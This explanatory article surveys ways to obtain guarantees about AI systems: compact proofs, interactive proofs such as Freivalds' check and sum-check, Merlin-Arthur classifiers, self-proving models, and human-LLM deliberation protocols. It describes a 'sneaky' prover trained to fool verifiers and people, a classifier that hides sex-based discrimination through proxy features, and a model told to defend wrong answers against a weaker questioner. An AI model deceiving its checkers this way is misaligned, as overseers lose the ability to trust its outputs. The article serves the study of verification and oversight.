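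The comparison with aircraft is convincing for the insulin pump, because researchers can repeatedly measure the effects of doses. It is much less convincing for a chatbot, because there is no well-tested model of how millions of people respond to its advice. The proposal extends existing engineering practice for narrow systems with measurable effects, but for general-purpose systems it depends on world models and specifications that don't yet exist. Much of the disagreement would probably disappear if both sides said which kind of system they had in mind.

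One line of work tries to shorten proofs about very large networks by using knowledge of how they operate internally. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are $64^4$ inputs, about 16.8 million, and running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. A shorter proof can use the fact that the network gives larger numbers more weight and then copies the number with the most weight to the output. A program bounds how badly each step can go wrong, without running every input, and uses those bounds to calculate a minimum accuracy.

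This guarantee covers average performance and has no sampling error. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that a more faithful account of the network's workings led to better bounds. The proof therefore depends partly on the quality of the explanation. The main obstacle was the many small effects in the parameters that follow no apparent pattern. Keeping a proof short means assuming that these effects all add up in the worst possible way, and a larger network would have far more of them. The task was also unusually easy to specify, because everyone agrees on what the largest number is.

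Supporters also hope AI will do much of the proving, and the 2026 competition offers some evidence that it could. The runner-up was Vibecheck, a verifier its developers built in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It settled 3,108 cases, 56 fewer than the winner, and got no penalties. But the developers could measure their progress against a large collection of networks with exact specifications, including some problems with known answers, and nobody has such a collection for questions like the one about ibuprofen.

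## Guarantees obtained by questioning a more capable system

If AI systems do much of the proving, the people and programs that rely on the results will often be unable to redo the work. Computer scientists have studied this situation since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier asks it questions and then accepts or rejects the claim. The verifier can be a simple program or, as later work proposes, a person. According to *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and also Babai, pioneered the definitions of proofs for a verifier that lacks the resources to decide the question directly.

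Suppose a waiter claims that two wines taste different, but his guest can't tell them apart. She tosses a coin out of his sight to decide which wine to pour, then asks him which it is. If he can taste a difference, he is right every time. If there is none, he can only guess, and the probability that he guesses right five times in a row is 1/32.

An interactive proof needs two properties. Completeness means that the verifier usually accepts a true claim from an honest prover. Soundness means that it rarely accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, state them for a prover $P$, a verifier $V$ and a claim $x$ roughly as follows:

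$$x \text{ true:}\quad \Pr[V \text{ accepts from } P] \ge 1-\epsilon_c$$

$$x \text{ false:}\quad \Pr[V \text{ accepts from } P'] \le \epsilon_s \ \text{ for every prover } P'$$

For five rounds of the wine test, $\epsilon_c$ is 0 and $\epsilon_s$ is 1/32. This value of $\epsilon_s$ holds only if the waiter can't see the coin, because a waiter who saw it land could name the right wine every time without tasting anything.

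### A random check of a matrix product

Freivalds published a check of this kind for arithmetic in 1977. A prover claims that the product of two matrices $A$ and $B$ is $C$. The verifier tosses a coin for each entry of a vector $t$, which makes the entry 0 or 1, and then compares $A(Bt)$ with $Ct$. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\10&9\end{pmatrix}$$

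The 9 is wrong and should be 8.

| $t$ | $A(Bt)$ | $Ct$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | fail |

A false product passes the check for at most half of the vectors. If $C$ is wrong, then $D = AB - C$ has a nonzero entry $D_{jk}$. Once every coin except the $k$th has been tossed, the last toss decides whether $D_{jk}$ is added to the $j$th entry of $Dt$, so at most one of its two outcomes can make that entry zero, as passing requires. The probability that a false product passes five checks with new random vectors is therefore at most $1/2^5 = 1/32$, and a true product always passes. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about 2 billion additions and multiplications, and the five checks take about 30 million.

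The prover has to commit to $C$ before the coin tosses. If it knew that $t$ would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column.

### Questioning a prover about the whole loan model

The verifier can run Freivalds' check alone once it has $C$, but it can check much more by questioning a more capable system. According to *State of the Art Report* (2023), Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One of them is deciding whether a model with yes/no features ever breaks a written policy.

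Suppose a vendor claims that the original loan model approves nobody with a low income. In fact, the model approves a low-income applicant exactly when the applicant has a good history (H) and a small loan (L). If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, the model's output for these applicants is the product $H \times L$. The sum of this product over the four low-income profiles is the number of profiles that violate the claim, which is 1, but the vendor says it is 0. The bank's program questions the vendor as follows, and both sides work with remainders after division by 101.

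1. The program asks for the sum over both loan sizes, as a straight-line formula in H. The true formula is $H \times 0 + H \times 1 = H$. But the formula's values at 0 and 1 have to add up to the claimed total of 0, so the vendor has to send a different line.
2. The program picks a random number from 0 to 100 for H, say 37. Two different lines agree on at most one of the 101 numbers, so the vendor is now almost certainly committed to a false value at $H = 37$.
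3. The program asks for the output at $H = 37$, as a formula in L. To match the false value, the vendor has to send another wrong line.
4. The program picks a random number for L, say 52, works out $37 \times 52$ itself and compares.

The vendor escapes detection with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. The formula has a value even at inputs that match no real profile, such as a credit history of 37, and a single breach in the table changes that value at almost all of them. Random probes of real profiles can easily miss a single breach. With 30 features, this method (the sum-check protocol) takes 29 rounds, and the program evaluates the model's formula once. More complicated formulas give curves instead of lines and need a prime larger than 101.

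An honest vendor still has to add up all the profiles, which is feasible for 30 features but not for 100. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies doubly-efficient interactive proofs, where the honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input. These proofs cover computations that were already feasible, so they don't make it computationally easy to prove that a large model has no bad inputs. For a neural network, someone would also have to convert its arithmetic to exact arithmetic.

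### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

The same division of roles can produce a guarantee about an explanation. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses three programs. Merlin sees the whole input and passes a small part of it to Arthur, who has to name the class from that part alone. Morgana also picks a part of the input, but tries to get Arthur to name the wrong class. Arthur doesn't know which of the two sent the part and may answer "Don't know!".

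Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a code. Suppose sea and sky appear equally often in photos of boats and photos of islands. Merlin could show a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, and Arthur would be right every time, although neither sea nor sky distinguishes boats from islands. Morgana breaks the code by showing the sky from a boat photo, which makes Arthur answer "island". Arthur's best response is to answer "Don't know!" to both patches, and Merlin then has to show something that only boats have.

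Wäldchen and colleagues measure a feature by its precision, the share of inputs containing it that belong to the same class as the input it came from. Their min-max theorem applies to a given Merlin and the Arthur that does best against the strongest possible Morgana. Let $\epsilon_M$ be the share of inputs on which this Arthur fails, because Merlin doesn't convince him of the right class or Morgana convinces him of the wrong one. Then Merlin's features have a precision of 1 on some set containing at least a share $1-\epsilon_M$ of the data.

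The proof starts by removing the inputs on which Arthur fails. If a feature that Merlin shows for a boat also appeared in one of the remaining island photos, Morgana could show it there and Arthur would say "boat". That photo would then already have been removed, so none of the remaining island photos contains such a feature.

The theorem leaves out the removed inputs, and these can matter a lot. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example with 14 images. One class has six images with a single fish each and one image with six pieces of fruit. The other class has six images with a single piece of fruit each and one image with all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and fruit for the second wherever he can. Arthur fails only on the two images with six items, so $\epsilon_M = 2/14 = 1/7$, and on the other twelve, a fish always indicates the first class. But any particular fish appears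 in exactly two images, one from each class, so its precision over the full data is 0.5, the same as chance.

They call the cause asymmetric feature correlation, written $\kappa$. Among the images with fish in the second class, the trout is in all of them (there is only one). In the first class it is in one of six, so $\kappa = 6$. A second theorem takes this into account. With classes of equal size and a Morgana as capable as Merlin, it guarantees

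$$\text{precision} \ge 1-\epsilon_c-\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s}{1-\epsilon_c+\kappa\,\epsilon_s}$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is how often Merlin fails and $\epsilon_s$ how often Morgana succeeds, each in the class where it happens more. Both are 1/7 here, so the bound is 5/14, about 0.36, and the true value of 0.5 respects it. Someone who assumed $\kappa = 1$ would calculate a "guarantee" of 0.71, which is false.

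The method's weak point is that nobody can currently confirm that a real dataset has a small $\kappa$. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that $\kappa$ is small, and conjecture that exploiting a large $\kappa$ would be computationally hard for a Merlin.

Their image results are encouraging but small in scale. They used handwritten digits, two at a time (2 and 4, or 6 and 9), and estimated precision by looking for other images that shared the pixels Merlin had chosen. For one 4 they found 13 such images, all 4s, and for one 2 they found 16, all 2s. They calculated the bound by assuming the unknown factors were small, and it never exceeded the measured precision. It was close to that precision when Merlin could show many pixels but fell sharply when he could show only a few, partly because Arthur then tended to give up on one of the digits.

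Another experiment tested whether Merlin could hide discrimination. The system was trained on census data to accept only men, and Merlin could show one feature per person, with a penalty for showing "sex". When Morgana had no influence on the training, Merlin showed "education" for men and "working hours" for women, and Arthur inferred each person's sex from the feature shown. When Arthur had to withstand Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to showing "sex". A heavier penalty made Merlin hide it again, but accuracy dropped to 45% and the discrimination stopped.

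An auditor could use this by bringing her own Morgana, provided it is about as powerful as the company's Merlin. But the researchers had removed "marital status" and "relationship" from the data because they are strongly correlated with sex. If they were included, Merlin could use them to communicate a person's sex honestly, since they do carry that information. The guarantee is also about classes in the data, whereas a sufficient explanation is about the model's output, and neither shows that a feature causes anything.

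### Answers that come with their own proof

A student who uses a model that scores 90% on algebra tests can't tell whether her question is among the 10% it gets wrong. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a "Self-Proving Model" to answer a question and then prove the answer to a fixed, hand-written verifier. The verifier rejects a wrong answer with high probability for every question and every model, including one designed with full knowledge of how the verifier works.

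Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to compute greatest common divisors in this way. Such an answer is easy to prove. If the model says that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, it can add that

$$4 \times 252 - 5 \times 198 = 18$$

The verifier checks this sum and checks that 18 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides this sum, so it can't be larger than 18. A model that answered 9 couldn't supply a matching sum, because every sum of multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

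The model's success rate is only an average over questions. If the model convinces the verifier on a share $\beta$ of questions and the soundness error is $s$, at least a share $\beta - s$ of its answers are right. The guarantee for the student's own question comes from the verifier. If the verifier rejects, she can ask again or look for a better model.

Even when the soundness error is small, an accepted answer can be more likely wrong than right. Suppose a poor model answers one question in 100 correctly, and the soundness error is 1/32. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts the right one and, on average, up to about three of the 99 wrong ones, so most of the accepted answers could be wrong. The remedy is to run more rounds, and after 20 rounds of Freivalds' check the soundness error is below one in a million.

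Amit and colleagues give two training methods. The first trains the model to imitate recorded conversations that the verifier accepted, and the second rewards the model whenever the verifier accepts. They regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is now common, as an implementation of the second method. But many of those rewards come from comparing an answer with a known one or running a few tests, and neither gives any guarantee on a new question. A Self-Proving Model needs a verifier that someone has proved sound. People can write such a verifier for computing common divisors, but not for predicting whether a customer will repay.

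### Training a model to be easy to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, replaced the hand-written verifier with a trained one. The OpenAI team used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems. In each round, they trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained a larger prover in two roles. They rewarded the "helpful" prover most for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover most for incorrect solutions that convinced it. They trained the next verifier on solutions from earlier provers.

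Over the rounds of training, the verifiers became harder to fool. People working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the training benefits users only if they get the helpful prover.

A prover trained only to be correct solved more problems, but people found its solutions hard to judge. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost by training for legibility a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes to reduce it by leaving the solver unchanged and training a separate "translator" to put its solutions into a checkable form.

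These gains were measured experimentally. Kirchner and colleagues also prove that a certain equilibrium of the game gives perfect completeness and soundness, but the proof assumes that the prover can be any function. They acknowledge that real language models don't fit this assumption and that training isn't guaranteed to find the equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day add a theoretical reason for caution. Without some restrictive assumptions, an equilibrium of the earlier one-message game by Anil and colleagues that inspired this work need not be a valid proof system, or vice versa.

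A legible solution may not reflect how the model found its answer, but by Fok and Weld's argument, this hardly matters to someone who only wants to check the answer.

### When the person asking the questions can make mistakes

In classical theory, the verifier carries out every check correctly, but people sometimes make mistakes. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out what can still be guaranteed when a language model defends a claim and a fallible person checks it. Their protocol limits the number of rounds to represent the person's limited patience.

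1. The claim stays fixed, along with any records it refers to. If the model revises its answer, a new review begins.
2. In each round, the person chooses a check, the model supplies the details she asks for, and she carries out the check.
3. If a check fails, she rejects the claim. If it passes, she increases an evidence value, which starts at 1.
4. She accepts once the value reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the risk of accepting a false claim that she is willing to take. For a risk of 5%, the threshold is 20. If she runs out of rounds first, she rejects.

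The size of the increase depends on two numbers. Let $q$ be the largest probability with which a false claim passes a correctly executed check, and let $c$ be the lowest probability that the person executes it correctly. In the worst case, a bungled check always passes. So a false claim passes with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q)$$

and every pass divides the evidence value by $\bar q$. For Freivalds' check $q$ is 0.5, and if $c$ is 0.99, then $\bar q = 0.505$. Successive passes raise the value to about 2.0, 3.9, 7.8, 15.4 and 30.4, so she accepts after the fifth.

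The first theorem bounds the probability that she accepts a false claim by $\delta$, however the model adapts its answers. When the claim is false, the evidence value behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is at best fair. A stake of 1 becomes $1/\bar q$ with probability at most $\bar q$ and is otherwise lost, so on average it never grows. A gambler who starts such a game with 1 euro has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever holding 20 euros.

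The second theorem concerns true claims. If an honest model responds adequately in round $m$ with probability at least $a_m$, and the checks reach the threshold in $K$ rounds, she accepts with probability at least

$$\prod_{m=1}^{K} a_m c_m$$

An honest model can still fail to establish a true claim if it cites the wrong record or the person misreads the right one. If both $a$ and $c$ are 0.99, a true claim passes one round with probability 0.98. A longer review raises the risk of rejecting a true claim and lowers the risk of accepting a false one.

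| Checks | A false claim passes all of them (at most) | A true claim passes all of them (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 98% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 92% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 67% |

A questioner who wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones needs exactly five checks. With four checks she accepts more than 5% of false claims, and with six she accepts only 89% of true ones.

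### Effort, fatigue and a timetable

In the table, $c$ stays at 0.99 however many checks there are. Zhang and colleagues also model a person with a fixed amount of effort, so more checks mean less effort for each. In this model, $c$ rises with the effort spent on a check and with the person's expertise, and falls exponentially with the amount she has to keep in mind. In one calculation with looser targets (10% and 80%), the shortest acceptable review had two checks at every level of effort they tried. The longest acceptable review grew from four checks to ten as total effort rose ninefold.

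Splitting a job into small checks can still reduce the risk of accepting a wrong answer. In an example with 20-by-20 matrices, a person who multiplies everything out is assumed to get it right 93.8% of the time. Her risk of accepting a false product could then be 6.2%, above the 5% target, even though the method is exact. Five of Freivalds' checks, which take the same total effort, reduce the risk to 3.3%. But these reliability figures were chosen for illustration, and with half the assumed mental load, the full multiplication meets both targets too.

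Their main example is less favourable to the method. A language model proposes a conference timetable of ten sessions and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists 100 requirements, one for each session's availability and two (room and speakers) for each of the 45 pairs of sessions. If a speaker has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, comparing those two entries is enough to reject the timetable.

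To decide whether to accept the timetable, the organiser checks requirements drawn at random. If there is a single conflict, each draw finds it with probability 1/100. If she carries out 90% of checks correctly, she needs 332 passes to reduce the risk of accepting a timetable with a conflict to 5%. An error-free organiser would need 299, the same number as for a fault rate of 1% in the previous section. If she makes only a fifth of her checks at random and uses the rest to follow up suspicious entries, the number rises to 1,663, because the theorem's bound relies only on the random checks. With 20 rounds, she would reject every timetable, good or bad.

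Checking all 100 requirements once would be much quicker, and an ordinary program could do it instantly. The example therefore illustrates how the protocol works more than why anyone would use it. It is still a useful contrast with the matrices, because algebra makes one wrong entry affect half of all possible questions, while a conflict in a timetable stays in one place.

The number $c$ is harder to justify. It has to hold for every answer the model might give, including accurate records whose layout makes them easy to misread. A success rate averaged over many people and tasks doesn't establish this. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their judgements of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

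### Simulations without people

Nobody has yet tested the protocol on people. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one language model defended its answer to a multiple-choice question and a second model questioned it. Most of the runs come from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). The next table compares the answers that the second model accepted unrevised with all the others. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. The runs on Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder test, used 513 questions.

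| Test | Defender and questioner | Right, if accepted unrevised | Right, otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 51% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 98% | 63% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 97% | 91% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 22% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 31% |

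Acceptance was evidence of a correct answer for two pairs on the science questions. The difference for the Gemini pair could be due to chance. On the harder test, the Claude pair showed the reverse, with Haiku accepting 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25% of its right ones. This could also be due to chance, or Haiku may have known too little to challenge the claims that mattered. The figures seem to depend on the run or the settings, since *Trust but Verify* gives 84% instead of 94% for the Claude pair on GPQA Diamond, with many more answers accepted.

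In a separate test, the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer. Haiku accepted it in 6% of runs, and in 9% when Sonnet was also told that it was facing a smaller model. These rates cover only two ways of lying, not all of them as the theorem does. The theorem also doesn't apply to these runs, because Haiku's questions were unrestricted and it had no fixed checks or threshold. Sedoc and colleagues say that formal guarantees don't carry over to language models used like this.

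### Which questions count as evidence

The guarantee holds only if someone knows, before asking, the probability $q$ that a check will expose a false claim whatever the model replies. Few everyday questions meet this condition.

| Claim | Check | Chance of exposing a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| This matrix product is right | Freivalds' check | At least 1/2 |
| This timetable meets all 100 requirements | Compare the records for a random one | At least 1/100 |
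| At most a tenth of the quotations in this report are wrong | Look up a random one | More than 1/10 |
| This approval follows the bank's policy | Look up the applicant's income | Certain, if the record is right |
| This applicant will repay | None available yet | None |
| Ibuprofen is safe with these tablets | Ask for the reasons and look them up | Unknown |

The claim about quotations is probably the most useful of these for someone using a language model. It allows a few errors, so the number of checks doesn't grow with the length of the report. If she accepts a report only when 29 randomly chosen quotations are all correct, and she makes no mistakes in checking them, a report with more than a tenth of its quotations wrong has less than a 5% chance of being accepted. She has to draw the quotations herself from the complete list, because the model could suggest only correct ones.

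The ibuprofen question fails for the same reason. The model determines which reasons the patient sees, and each may be true while the one interaction that matters is missing. A complete and reliable list of interactions would solve the problem, but the patient could then check her tablets against it without the model. Zhang and colleagues also exclude matters of taste, contested judgements, and claims about how a program behaves on every input. The sum-check protocol can handle some claims of this last kind, but only if the verifier is a program and there is an exact formula for the model.

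Requests for clarification use up a round of the protocol without providing evidence. A fluent model can give good answers to "What do you mean by that?" and "Why do you think so?" whether or not its claim is true, so $q$ is 1 and the evidence value does not change, even if the person feels more convinced. Clarification can still help the person find what to check. For example, the organiser may ask why Lee's name appears twice. Whatever the model answers, she can then compare the two entries and reject the timetable if they overlap.
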